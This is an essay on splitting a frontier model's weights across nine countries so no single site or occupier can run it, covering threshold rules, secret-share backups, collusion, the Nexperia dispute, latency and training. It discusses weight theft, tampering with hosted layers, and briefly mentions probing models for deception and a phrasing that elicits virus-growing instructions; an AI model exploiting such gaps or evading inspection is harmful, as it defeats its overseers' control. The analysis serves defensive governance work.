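A small piece is also easy to steal. At 400 gigabits per second, Alice's 25 GB takes half a second to copy, and an engineer could carry it out of the building on a phone. Bob already has the other 79 layers, so he would then have the whole model permanently. He might also train a replacement. A small piece would not necessarily need little training to replace, because Martic and colleagues found that the amount depends mainly on the type and position of the missing part. When they changed the width of every layer in an image classifier, the number of weights changed about tenfold, but the relative amount of training needed to replace a layer hardly changed. The handful of special experts may still be easy to replace, because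 an occupier who knew their role would mainly have to reproduce a few very large activations, although Su and colleagues did not try to train replacements.

### Why most designs cut between layers

The table compares the nine-way cuts with the uneven one.

| Cut | What one site holds | Transfers per token | What an occupier can run at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole layers | Eight or nine layers | 8, plus the chosen token | Nothing that answers a prompt |
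| Slices | A ninth of every matrix | 2,560 | Probably only nonsense |
| Experts, at random | Attention, router and a ninth of the experts | About 800 | A complete but very weak model |
| First layer apart, two sites | One layer, or the other 79 | 1, plus the chosen token | Nothing that answers a prompt, unless the missing layer leaks |

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) describes a system for people who train and run a model together without trusting one another. The system splits the model into pipeline stages so that each participant communicates only with its neighbors. PETALS divides models the same way, as do Alice and Bob.

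The choice also fits how data centers already work, because engineers often slice layers within a machine and put different layers on different machines. A country that holds nine layers can slice them or spread their experts over any number of its own chips. This does not make the partners less secure, because an army that seizes the site gets all of those chips anyway.

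## Which groups of sites can run the model, and which can stop it

If the model's 80 layers are simply divided among nine countries, each country holds layers that no other country has. Any one government can therefore halt the model, and a fire at one site could destroy it permanently. The other eight countries would still have about 71 of the layers, but they could not run the model.

In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) had to annul an election because one of three trustees lost his part of the key to the online ballot. Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* explains that decryption required all three parts so that no two trustees could conspire to read the votes. According to Turner, a journalist at the news site Digit, the association then promised a new rule under which any two of the three parts are enough.

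Under a k-of-n threshold rule, any k of the n sites can run the model, and no smaller group can. To stop it, at least n − k + 1 sites must refuse to take part, which leaves fewer than k willing. Under Forethought's six-of-nine rule, four founders would have to refuse. The number of sites needed to run the model and the number needed to stop it add up to n + 1, so for a given n, raising one lowers the other.

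Accidents are easier to guard against than refusals. Long and colleagues' system keeps several replicas of every pipeline stage, so no stage disappears when a participant drops out. A country could likewise keep a second copy of its shard in another of its own cities. That copy would survive a fire at the first site, and it wouldn't help an occupier, because an army that can seize one site can seize the other. But a government that refused to cooperate would control both copies. Only a copy in another country would get around a refusal, and placing copies abroad weakens the split.

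### What redundancy costs

Suppose any two of three sites should be able to run the 80-layer model. The partners cut it into three pieces, and each site stores two of them:

| Site | Layers it stores | Layers it lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 28–80 | 1–27 |
| 2 | 1–27 and 55–80 | 28–54 |
| 3 | 1–54 | 55–80 |

Any two sites together hold the whole model, because each site lacks a different third. If site 2 burns down, site 3 runs layers 1 to 54 and site 1 runs the rest. The drawback is that someone who captures one site lacks only a third of the model, instead of the two-thirds they would lack if the model were split three ways without overlap.

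The cost for other values of k and n follows from two requirements. Any k sites together must have every piece, so no piece can be missing from k sites at once. And any k − 1 sites must lack something, so for each group of k − 1 there has to be a piece that none of its members holds. Every site outside the group must hold that piece, or it would be missing from k sites. Each group of k − 1 therefore needs its own piece, which the partners withhold from exactly that group. The number of pieces is the number of such groups:

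C(n, k − 1) = n! / ((k − 1)! × (n − k + 1)!)

If the pieces are equal in size, each site is missing (k − 1)/n of the model, because it belongs to that fraction of the groups. A group one site short of the threshold is missing exactly one piece.

*Multiple assignment scheme*, by Ito, Saito and Nishizeki, gives this construction for secret sharing, which they first published in 1987. Their pieces are secret shares, so a group that lacks one piece learns nothing about the secret, whereas each piece of a real model contains working weights.

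For a six-of-nine rule, the formula gives 126 pieces, the same as the number of padlocks in Shamir's puzzle under that rule. Each country stores 56 pieces and lacks the other 70, or 56 percent of the model. Any five countries together lack only one piece, which in a 2 TB model is 16 GB, or about two-thirds of one layer. The table shows how much of the model a captor would lack under three rules for nine sites.

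| Sites captured | All nine needed | Eight of nine | Six of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 89% | 78% | 56% |
| 2 | 78% | 58% | 28% |
| 3 | 67% | 42% | 12% |
| 4 | 56% | 28% | 4% |
| 5 | 44% | 17% | 0.8% |
| 6 | 33% | 8% | Nothing |
| 7 | 22% | 3% | Nothing |
| 8 | 11% | Nothing | Nothing |

Making the pieces different sizes can't improve the worst case. The pieces have to add up to the whole model, so if some are larger than 1/126 of it, others must be smaller. The six-of-nine rule also takes extra memory because it stores each piece at four sites, so the partners need enough chips to hold four copies of the model.

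The partners can back up the model using secret shares, which reveal nothing about a shard to someone who holds only five of them. Each country runs one shard, a ninth of the layers, and the partners also split every shard into nine shares, any six of which can rebuild it. If one country drops out, six others send their shares of its shard to a site with spare chips, which rebuilds it. A shard is about 220 GB, so at 400 gigabits per second the six shares would arrive in under half a minute. Someone who captured five sites would have five real shards but too few shares to rebuild the other four, and would lack 44 percent of the model instead of 0.8 percent.

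Distributing shares seems clearly better than distributing real pieces of the model, provided the partners can tolerate a short interruption. The protection weakens with use, because a site that rebuilds a neighbor's shard then holds two-ninths of the model unless it deletes the extra shard, and the others have to trust that it has. Partners who expect frequent power cuts should keep domestic spares for those and save the shares for real emergencies.

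### A partner with a veto

The rules so far treat all sites alike, but Ito and colleagues' method also works for rules that don't. One example is a rule that an American negotiator would probably ask for, which lets six founders run the model only if the US is one of them.

The model must then be split so that neither the eight other founders together nor the US with only four of them can run it. To stop the eight, the US alone holds one piece. There are 70 ways to choose four partners to join the US, so stopping those groups takes 70 more pieces, each held only by the other four partners. The American piece can be any size the partners agree on. If it is half the model, the US alone and the eight others together each lack half. But the US with four partners lacks only one of the 70 smaller pieces, about 0.7 percent of the model.

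This kind of veto also means that no other country has a copy of the American piece. The other founders would depend on the US to keep good backups, and they would lose the model if the US left, even if all eight wanted to continue.

### When two sites are really one

This arithmetic assumes that the partners have counted the sites correctly. Forethought wants half of the project's computing power in the US. Suppose the project has 18 equal data centers, nine of them American, and the engineers treat each data center as a site. A two-thirds rule would then require 12 of the 18 sites and split the model into 31,824 pieces. The American government could seize its nine data centers at once, and it would lack only 36 of those pieces, or 0.1 percent of the model. If the engineers had treated each country as one site instead, the US would lack 56 percent.

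If the model is split equally among nine countries with different numbers of chips, it can't use all of the chips. Each country does a ninth of the work for every token, so the countries with the fewest chips limit the speed. If the US has half of the chips and the others have a sixteenth each, the US can use only an eighth of its chips for this model, and 44 percent of the project's chips have to do something else. Giving the US half of the layers would use every chip, but the US would then lack only half of the model instead of eight ninths. In both cases, the US has half of the project's chips for training the parts it lacks.

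Alliances can also make separate countries behave like one site. The Five Eyes countries are five of the nine founders, one short of the threshold. If the founders used real pieces and a six-of-nine rule, the alliance would lack one piece out of 126. The founders could make that piece much larger, perhaps a fifth of the model, and store it in the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The other 125 pieces would shrink, so less likely coalitions would have even less to replace. The founders would have to say, while drafting the treaty, which members they most expect to collude against the others.

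Who owns a site matters as well as where it is. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint project for countries other than the US and China. It advises the project to rely as little as possible on computing power that is in non-member states or belongs to foreign companies, because renting creates vulnerabilities that grow over time. Partners may struggle to follow this advice, since by the paper's figures the US has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent.

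The people who operate a site's machines may not need to be in the same country. If administrators in one capital can log in to all nine sites, they can copy all nine shards remotely, and their country then has the whole model. To prevent this, each country needs its own staff, who alone can read its shard. If all nine sites run the same chips with the same software, a malicious update from one supplier could also stop them all or send their shards abroad. The partners could inspect updates before installing them, or buy from different suppliers, although most of the leading AI chips come from one American company.

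Courts can also order companies to hand over data stored in other countries. Congress passed the US CLOUD Act in 2018 after a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The act requires American cloud providers that receive a valid order to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. It was written for criminal investigations, and a provider can contest an order, so it is far from clear that a court would apply it to the weights of a jointly owned model. But if one American company ran all nine sites, a single order to its headquarters might cover every shard. Customers often protect stored data by keeping the encryption key themselves, but that doesn't work for a running model because its weights have to be readable.

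### Nexperia, a production line in two halves

In October 2025 a dispute between the Netherlands and China cut Nexperia's production line in two. Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company. It ships more than 110 billion simple components a year, according to its *Update on company developments* (2025), and carmakers need them for headlights, airbags and brakes. Its factories in Hamburg and Manchester make wafers, the silicon discs that carry the circuits. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines turn the wafers into finished chips and test them. The plant in Dongguan, in southern China, handled about 70 percent of shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

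On September 30, 2025, the Dutch economy minister invoked an emergency law, fearing that Nexperia's chief executive, the founder of Wingtech, was moving technology and money out of the company. The order let the minister block or reverse company decisions while production continued, according to the Dutch government's *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). A week later, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed Wingtech's voting rights in Nexperia under an administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought that case, and the Dutch government denies any part in it in *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). American officials had also warned that Nexperia might lose access to the US market if the chief executive stayed, according to court papers cited in DutchNews' *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June*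 (2025).

China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants. On October 26 the Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, saying that the local managers had refused to pay for them, taken the company's official seals and opened their own bank accounts. Headquarters lost control of the Chinese plants when the people who ran them stopped taking its instructions, and neither government had to send soldiers into a factory.

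Each side now had half a production line. The Dutch side had wafers but had lost most of its capacity to turn them into chips, so it sold some wafers directly to customers. The Chinese side had the Dongguan plant and, by headquarters' estimate, enough stock for several months, but no new wafers. ClickOrlando's *Dutch court orders investigation into chipmaker Nexperia and upholds Chinese CEO's suspension* (2026) reports that Honda and other carmakers had to halt some production. China lifted its export ban after Presidents Trump and Xi met in late October, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on November 19, but the two halves of the company stayed separate. In March 2026 headquarters disabled its Chinese staff's office computer accounts. Tom's Hardware's *China warns of fresh chip shortage as Nexperia dispute escalates again* reports that headquarters denied this had affected production,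 while China's commerce ministry insisted that it had.

Both sides then began replacing what they lacked. The Chinese company turned to domestic wafer makers, whose discs were 12 inches across instead of the 6 and 8 inches used in Europe. It announced small batches in March 2026. *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, describes mass production after less than 11 months. Yicai Global, which interviewed the head of the Chinese company, describes July and August as "risk production," an early stage when a factory makes chips before it has finished proving the process. The company claims to have delivered more than 40 billion chips in those 11 months. Dongguan alone would normally have shipped about 70 billion in that time, and some of the 40 billion probably came from old stock.

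The Dutch side expanded its plants in Malaysia and the Philippines and signed partnerships with Tata Electronics in India and Polar Semiconductor in the US. By October 2026 it had installed capacity for about 55 billion chips a year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). Its revenue in the summer quarter was $389 million, about three-quarters of the undivided company's quarterly average in 2024. It booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for 2025, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech fared worse, with revenue falling 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026).

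The division hurt both sides badly, but it didn't prevent the break, and within a year each had replaced much of the missing half. Governments that split a model should expect an occupier to try to do the same. The occupier might succeed faster or more slowly, because a model differs from a chip factory in several ways.

Nexperia's Chinese managers could buy wafers from other companies because many factories make them. Nobody sells layers 41 to 80 of a particular model, and layers from a different model would not fit, so the occupier has to train replacements or steal the originals. But the occupier may already have the chips and data for training, and would not need to build a factory. The original layers are also far easier to steal than Nexperia's Hamburg plant, because they can be copied onto a disk.

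Dongguan could work through its stock of wafers for months, but a split model stops within a fraction of a second of losing a stage, because activations are useful only for the token they belong to. Refusing to cooperate therefore gives a site much more leverage than it did at Nexperia. Both halves of Nexperia also had something to sell from the first day, whereas a site with ten middle layers can sell only the layers themselves.

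### Deadlock

Sites that can stop the model can do so for any reason. If the model is split nine ways and needs all nine sites to run, New Zealand alone could shut it down after losing a vote, or threaten to do so in a trade dispute. If any six of the nine sites can run it, a shutdown is harder because four countries have to take part.

Intelsat, the satellite consortium that Forethought uses as a template, dealt with the problem through its voting rules. According to *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, the US began with about 60 percent of the votes and could never fall below 50.5 percent, so nothing passed without it. Important decisions also needed another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. For budgets, contracts and launches, this extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together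 had exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them forever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

A set of secret shares can't lower its own threshold after 60 days, as a treaty can. The founders could get the same effect by giving a tenth share to a neutral custodian, with instructions to release it if a deadlock lasts 60 days. Five founders could then unlock the model with the custodian's help. But the custodian would have to keep the share in some country, and that country's government might try to obtain it. For a running model, the founders would need a more cumbersome arrangement, such as a custodian with chips and a spare shard.

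Nexperia's two halves couldn't rely on courts to settle their dispute. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw two claims it had brought in Dongguan, and set fines of up to €300 million for violating the ruling. Wingtech answered that the ruling has no effect under Chinese law, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). A court in The Hague had meanwhile barred Wingtech from using a Chinese judgment inside the EU, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Each court has the most power over the half in its own country, but a split model most needs courts that can enforce rulings on the half abroad.

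A deadlock doesn't hurt all partners equally. If a country's hospitals and ministries depend on the model, every day without it puts pressure on the government to give in. A right to stop the model is therefore most useful to a country that can manage without it. The US could probably hold out longest, because it has other powerful models at home.

### Inspecting, repairing and updating a split model

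Some safety tests work as well on a split model as on a whole one. For example, testers can send the model prompts and read the answers to find out whether it will help someone build a weapon. In other tests, they examine the model's internals, for instance by recording activations in many layers and searching for signs that the model is deceiving its users. Each site can record its own activations, but someone has to combine the records.

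This is risky because records of a stage's inputs and outputs are ideal training data for a replacement. An inspector with enough records from site B would have much of what an occupier of site A needs to replace B's stage. The partners could send the inspector's program to each site and let only short results leave, or pool the records in a secure enclave. Either would slow research that depends on exploring the records freely.

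The partners also have to check one another. A country could secretly retrain the layers it hosts to make the model favor its interests, and the other partners would see nothing but slightly different activations. The country hosting the last stage could tamper most easily, since it picks the tokens and can change an answer without retraining anything. Checking each shard against a digital fingerprint agreed in advance can show that the right file is on the disk, but not that the chips are using it.

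If two countries hold the same shard, the partners can check them by feeding both the same activations and comparing the results, allowing for small rounding differences between chips. A larger difference means that one country has a fault or is cheating, and with a third holder the partners can usually tell which country it is. If each shard is at only one running site, the partners can't make this comparison. They could rebuild a shard from its secret shares for an occasional audit, but the auditing site would then have seen that shard.

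To update the model, the sites have to agree on the exact token at which they will all switch to the new version. Engineers retrain the layers to work with each other's activations, so if six countries switch and three stay with the old version, the answers may get worse or turn to nonsense. The sites also have to keep the old shards for a while in case the new version has problems.

A country can also refuse to install an update. Suppose testers find that a certain phrasing makes the model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, and engineers train a correction that changes every layer. In a plain nine-way split, if one government refuses the correction, the partners must either run the flawed version or run nothing. They could ask the country with the last stage to filter the answers in the meantime, which requires no change to the weights and can start within hours, but that country would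 then decide for all nine what the model is allowed to say.

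## Latency and bandwidth when every token crosses borders

Even when all the partners cooperate, a split model has to wait for the network. In a nine-way cut by layers, each token makes a trip through all nine countries and back to the first before work on the next token can begin. The time per token is the computing time plus the delay, or latency, of one full trip around the sites:

T = C + d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

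Here C is the total computing time across all sites, dᵢ is the one-way delay from site i to the next, and dₙ is the delay from the last site back to the first. One user gets 1/T tokens per second.

Better chips shorten C, but the length of the cable sets a minimum for the delays. Light travels through glass fiber at about 200,000 km per second, so every 1,000 km of cable adds 5 ms each way.

### Two rings and a nine-country tour

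Suppose the three sites of a split model are in Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo. The straight lines between them add up to about 26,000 km, so one trip around the loop takes at least 130 ms. Even if computing took no time, a user would get fewer than eight tokens per second. A loop through Dublin, London and Amsterdam is about 1,600 km long, and a trip around it takes 8 ms.

Real networks are slower. Microsoft's published median round-trip times between its cloud regions in June 2025 were about 72 ms between Virginia and Dublin, 232 ms between Dublin and Tokyo, and 164 ms between Tokyo and Virginia. One trip around the ring takes half the total, about 235 ms, compared with about 22 ms for the European ring.

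Most of the excess latency on the long ring comes from the stretch between Dublin and Tokyo. The shortest path crosses northern Russia, but cables take a longer route. Microsoft says its London–Tokyo traffic runs through France, Arabia and India. A more direct cable would reduce the ring's latency, but not below 130 ms.

Network detours can affect latency more than distance does. For *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, Cunningham (2026) rented chips in Texas from two companies. One offered a direct connection, with a round trip of 80 to 100 ms. The other sent all traffic through Virginia, which raised the round trip to 200–400 ms.

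The route through Forethought's nine founding countries would be longer. The shortest sensible order is roughly the US, Canada, the UK, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and back to the US. One circuit takes about 350 ms by Microsoft's figures. The partners would have to assign the model's layers in that order, because if the layers alternated between Europe and the Pacific, data would cross the world several times per token.

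The table shows how these delays affect a chain of reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers a hard question. It assumes a 50,000-token chain and a 2 TB model that needs 13 ms of computing per token, the time eight current chips take to read all the weights.

| Sites | Network delay per token | Tokens per second | Time for 50,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site | None | about 75 | 11 minutes |
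| Dublin, London, Amsterdam (straight fiber) | 8 ms | 48 | 18 minutes |
| Dublin, London, Amsterdam (measured) | 22 ms | 29 | 29 minutes |
| Virginia, Dublin, Tokyo (straight fiber) | 130 ms | 7 | 2 hours |
| Virginia, Dublin, Tokyo (measured) | 235 ms | 4 | 3 hours 27 minutes |
| Nine founders (measured) | 350 ms | 2.8 | 5 hours |

People read at roughly five to ten tokens per second, so the European ring would feel quick in conversation and the other two would feel sluggish. The difference matters more for long reasoning, because the user has to wait for it to finish.

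Splitting a model within its layers would be far slower than splitting it between them. If Virginia and Dublin each held a slice of every layer, a 100-layer model would need 200 exchanges per token, two for each layer. At about 35 ms per exchange, each token would take 7 seconds, and a chain of 50,000 tokens would take about four days. Dividing the experts between Virginia and Dublin could take nearly 6 seconds per token in an 80-layer model. Computing on secret shares would also be slow because the sites must exchange numbers within every layer.

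### Why bandwidth matters less

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. In *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023) varied bandwidth and delay separately while testing PETALS, their system for running large models on volunteers' computers. They split Llama 2, a model with 70 billion weights, over three servers with one modest chip each. With round trips under 5 ms, the model produced 2.29 tokens per second whether the bandwidth was 1 gigabit or 100 megabits per second. Raising the round trip to 100 ms cut the speed to 1.57 tokens per second.

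These results fit the formula closely. The time per token rose by 200 ms, from 437 to 637 ms, which is what four one-way crossings of 50 ms would add: one from the user to the first server, two between servers, and one back to the user.

Bandwidth mattered little because the activations for one token are small. In the 405-billion-weight version of Llama, they are a list of 16,384 two-byte numbers, or 32 KB. Sending 32 KB at 400 gigabits per second takes less than a millionth of a second, but the data then takes tens of milliseconds to arrive. A user who receives four tokens per second needs only about 1 megabit per second at each crossing, which a home connection can easily provide.

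A busy service needs much more bandwidth. At a million tokens per second and 32 KB per token, each crossing carries about 260 gigabits per second. A single connection inside a data center can carry more than that, and a modern undersea cable can carry hundreds of times as much. Bandwidth limits only the service's total output, and governments that can afford the model can raise that limit by renting more cable capacity. The limit for each user is delay, which extra capacity can't remove because the distance between Tokyo and Dublin is fixed.

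It becomes a real obstacle on cheap connections. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, write the time for one crossing as

delay + (B × D) / S

where B is the number of requests sent together, D is the size of the activations for one token and S is the bandwidth. They ran a 30-billion-weight model on three machines in Maryland, North Carolina and Pennsylvania, with 32 requests at a time. Each crossing carried 416 KB. On the slower link, at 76.5 megabits per second, sending that much takes 44 ms, more than light needs to cross the Pacific. The network took up 57 percent of the total time, compared with 18 percent when the same machines were on a fast local network.

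Long prompts also use a lot of bandwidth, because the model reads the whole prompt in one pass. For a 100,000-token document, about 3.3 GB of activations must go over each border crossing. This takes a fifteenth of a second at 400 gigabits per second but more than four minutes at 100 megabits per second. Latency hardly matters here, because the activations make each crossing only once.

### Many slow conversations at once

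While one user's activations are travelling to Dublin, the site in Virginia can work on other users' requests. The number of requests in progress has to equal the tokens produced per second multiplied by the time per token. The Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo ring needs about 248,000 requests in progress to produce a million tokens per second, with each request receiving four tokens per second. A model used by nine countries could well have that many.

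Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM, a 176-billion-weight model, on ten servers a few milliseconds apart. A single user got 1.65 tokens per second. With ten users at once, each got 1.17, so the total rose sevenfold. Delay also slowed PETALS much less when it processed existing text in bulk than when it wrote new text. An extra 100 ms per round trip slowed writing with Llama 2 by 31 percent, but the processing of 64 passages together by only 8 percent.

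Serving more requests takes more memory, because the sites keep data from each request's earlier tokens. According to Prime Intellect's *Planetary-Scale Inference* (2025), a plan by a company that runs models on scattered computers, the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 needs 0.82 MB for each token stored. A request of 4,096 tokens takes 3.35 GB, so an 80 GB chip has room for only 15 such requests alongside the weights.

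Dividing those 15 requests into three groups of five, so that each of three sites always has a group to work on, keeps all the sites busy but doesn't increase the output. A chip generating text spends most of its time reading weights from its memory, which takes about as long for five requests as for 15, and each site now handles only a third as many requests at a time. Dividing requests into groups helps only if the service has room for additional requests.

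Newer models store much less data per token, and that data can be kept in a computer's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than the memory on the chips. When Chen and colleagues moved it there, they could run the 30-billion-weight model on two machines instead of three. On slow links, output rose by 22 percent because the activations crossed between machines fewer times. Governments could recover most of the lost output in such ways, mainly by spending more on memory.

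None of this speeds up a single long task. A mathematical proof in which each step depends on the one before still takes three and a half hours instead of 11 minutes, whereas the model can process a hundred thousand letters in parallel and finish the last one almost as soon as it would if it weren't split. Some long tasks can be divided among several copies of the model, but the copies then have to wait for one another's results.

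Commercial services avoid the problem by keeping complete models in several places. *HACO* (2026) describes how Amazon's Bedrock service can send a request to a data center in another region. *PDD* (2026) divides a single request between data centers, where some machines mainly process the prompt and others generate most of the answer. In tests with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-pro, the handover took at most 321 ms. That is longer than a trip around the Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo ring, but it happens between phases of the work instead of at every token. A government that seized one of these data centers would get the complete weights.

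### Guessing ahead

To speed up one task without moving the sites, the partners have to get more than one token from each trip. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model at the first site drafts the next few tokens. The split model then processes the whole draft in one trip, much as it would a short prompt, and computes which token it would have chosen at each position. The last site accepts the draft up to the first disagreement, uses the split model's token there and discards the rest.

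Suppose the small model drafts "is the capital of" and the large one would have written "is the largest city." The trip yields the three tokens "is," "the" and "largest." If the large model always picks its highest-scoring token, the finished text is the same as it would be without the drafts.

If each trip yields *a* tokens on average, the time per token falls from T to about T/a, plus the time spent drafting. For example, if the small model guesses each token correctly 80 percent of the time, a four-token draft yields 3.4 tokens per trip. Even an endless draft would yield only five, because one guess in five is wrong and everything after a wrong guess is wasted. At 3.4 tokens per trip, the 50,000-token chain on the Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo ring would take about an hour instead of three and a half, not counting drafting.

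Cunningham measured much smaller gains over a real long-distance link. He kept the first two and last two layers of a 7-billion-weight model on his own computer and ran the rest on a rented chip with a round-trip delay of about 80 ms. Each token took 120 ms, of which 77 ms was network delay. He used lookahead decoding, in which the large model, rather than a separate draft model, makes rough attempts at later tokens, and the software saves short sequences from these attempts as guesses. The guesses raised the speed from 8.3 to 9.3 tokens per second, and from 8.0 to 8.7 for a 12-billion-weight model.

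Each trip yielded only about 1.2 tokens on average. Programs are repetitive, so guessing worked better on them and made the smaller model 27 percent faster. Creative writing got slightly slower, because the extra guesses took time to process and few of them were right.

A trained draft model predicts tokens more accurately. Song, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Speculative Decoding in Decentralized LLM Inference*, used one with two 8-billion-weight models, each split over four to eight machines. The models ran up to 2.6 times as fast on programming and school mathematics, with nearly four tokens per round. Some of that gain comes from checking unimportant tokens less strictly, so the text is no longer exactly what the large model would have produced. The machines were on a very fast local network, and the experiment didn't test long links. The same drafts should help at least as much there,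 because waiting takes up more of the time.

Drafting uses more bandwidth, because the sites send activations for the rejected guesses as well. Chen and colleagues calculated when it pays off. If computing time is ignored, their condition is

S > B × (N − a) × D / ((a − 1) × t)

where N is the number of guesses sent per request and t is the delay of one crossing. With 32 requests at a time, their software switched drafting off on every link of 500 megabits per second or less. Governments would have far better links. For 10,000 requests at a time, eight guesses each, four tokens gained per trip, 32 KB per token and 78 ms per crossing, the threshold is about 45 gigabits per second. Governments can afford that, and in return they save time they couldn't otherwise buy.

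In *FlowSpec* (2025), the small model keeps drafting while the large one checks earlier guesses that are still passing through the sites. This keeps the machines busy when there are few requests, but a wrong guess still adds the delay of a full trip through the sites.

The draft model creates a security problem, because it is a complete working model at a single site. The partners would want it weak enough that losing it would do little harm, but a weaker model guesses wrong more often. Lookahead decoding avoids this risk but speeds up generation less.

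### From PETALS to 744 billion weights

PETALS was also the first system to show how a model of this size performs when split across an ocean. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on 14 small servers in Europe and North America. It produced 0.83 tokens per second, which is too slow for conversation, although much of the slowness was due to old chips. Three powerful chips in a single machine together ran the same model at 2.46 tokens per second.

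Volunteers' computers often drop out, so PETALS has the user's computer keep a copy of the activations it sends to each stage. If a server fails, another server with the same layers can use that copy to catch up. For governments, such a copy would also be dangerous, because an occupier could use it to train a replacement for a stage.

Later systems are faster. *Parallax* (2025) measures the delays between scattered machines and assigns layers accordingly, as the nine founders would have to. c0mpute's *Shard* splits GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with 744 billion weights, across seven workstation chips in six US states. It produces about 30 tokens per second over the ordinary internet, and no machine holds the whole model. That leaves 33 ms per token for all crossings and computing. A round trip between Virginia and California takes about 70 ms, so either the machines are fairly close together or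 each trip yields several tokens. This is encouraging for partners in one part of the world, since the formula gives about the same speed for the European ring.

Other recent systems are designed to maximize total output. Chen and colleagues' software produced 67 tokens per second with a 30-billion-weight model over links of only 20 megabits per second, 1.76 times as many as PETALS. It was handling 32 requests at once, so each got only about two tokens per second. They recommend it for work that can wait, such as processing large collections of documents. Prime Intellect has split models such as DeepSeek-R1 by layers over the internet to generate training data, where nobody is waiting for a particular answer.

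The open-source program *Mesh LLM* also splits ordinary models by layers. With mixture-of-experts models, it instead divides the experts so that the machines don't need to exchange any data while generating an answer. This removes the delay, but only because each machine can answer alone, which is what the partners in a split model are trying to prevent.

A different kind of model might avoid the trade-off. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) split an ordinary model across three computers on the public internet, and it produced about 2.8 tokens per second. Their alternative starts with random noise for a whole passage, and each block of layers removes some of it until only text remains. A passage of any length therefore needs only one trip through the computers. If a model could write 500 tokens per trip, the Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo ring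 would finish the chain of 50,000 tokens in under half a minute, not counting the extra computing time.

So far they have shown this only for speed. Their large models had up to 76 billion weights, but these were random, so the models produced no meaningful text. A much smaller model, trained on Wikipedia articles, predicted text nearly as well as an ordinary model of similar size. Nobody knows whether a frontier model built this way would reason as well as one that writes a token at a time, and the partners would have to choose this design before training.

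### Competing with a model that is whole

If an AI agent has to write a million tokens to complete a large programming project, an undivided model needs less than four hours, the European ring about ten hours, and the nine founders more than four days. Speculative decoding would shorten all three times. It would probably help the split models more, because drafting takes little time compared with a long network trip, but it wouldn't close the gap with the undivided model.

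Faster chips will make the nine founders' model even slower relative to the undivided model. If a new generation halves the computing time, the undivided model becomes twice as fast, while the founders' model speeds up by less than 2 percent. Other protective measures add much less delay. When Long and colleagues changed the shards every 30 seconds, so that pieces stolen at different times no longer fit together, each token took only 3 percent longer.

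Distance does the most harm when each step depends on the last, as in research, where one experiment's result determines the next. A laboratory that waits days for an answer its rival gets in hours can fall behind even if both produce the same number of tokens per day. Delay matters less if the experiments take weeks, and hardly at all for translating documents or testing a new model on thousands of separate questions. It also matters little during training, because the sites can exchange large updates at intervals. Rahman found that delay had no significant effect on this.

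Countries that have no other way to get a powerful model have the best reason to accept the slowdown. If a government would otherwise rent access from a foreign company that can cut it off, a slow model of its own may be worth having. The US has less reason to accept the slowdown because it has powerful undivided models at home. Under Forethought's plan, it would also host half of the computing power, and its engineers would see every day how much faster the model could run there.

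Partners could also agree to split their model if their rivals split theirs. Both sides would then lose about the same amount of time. But a secret undivided copy needs only eight chips, so each side would have to trust the other a great deal or inspect it very thoroughly.

The easiest way to reduce the delay is to place the sites close together. One trip around a ring through the UK, the Netherlands and Germany takes about 21 ms, less than a tenth of the time for the Virginia, Dublin and Tokyo ring. But the other founders would then have no shard, and so no physical means of stopping the model. Neighbors are also more likely to be drawn into the same war, or to act together against the other partners. The countries that would be hardest to seize at once are usually far apart, so the partners have to accept more delay to get that security.

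The pressure to assemble the model in one place would be greatest in an emergency. If a cyberattack were shutting down hospitals and the model needed five hours to find the cause, the partners would have a strong argument for doing so. Six of the nine countries could assemble it in a few minutes by combining their backup shares.

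## Training a model that is never whole at one site

If the partners train the model in one data center and split it afterwards, that data center has held every weight, and the partner hosting it may have kept a copy. Suppose the US hosts the training, sends the other eight founders their layers and announces that it has deleted everything but its own. The others can stop the shared service by withholding their layers, but they can't tell whether the US has a full copy that it can run without them.

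### Copies left over from training

Training leaves behind many copies of the model's weights. Chips fail so often in a large run that engineers regularly save a checkpoint, a snapshot of all the weights, and restart from the latest one after a failure. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its 405-billion-weight Llama 3, or about one every three hours. A dishonest host could use a checkpoint instead of the final version. One saved 90 percent of the way through already works, and only the last tenth of the training would have to be redone to finish it.

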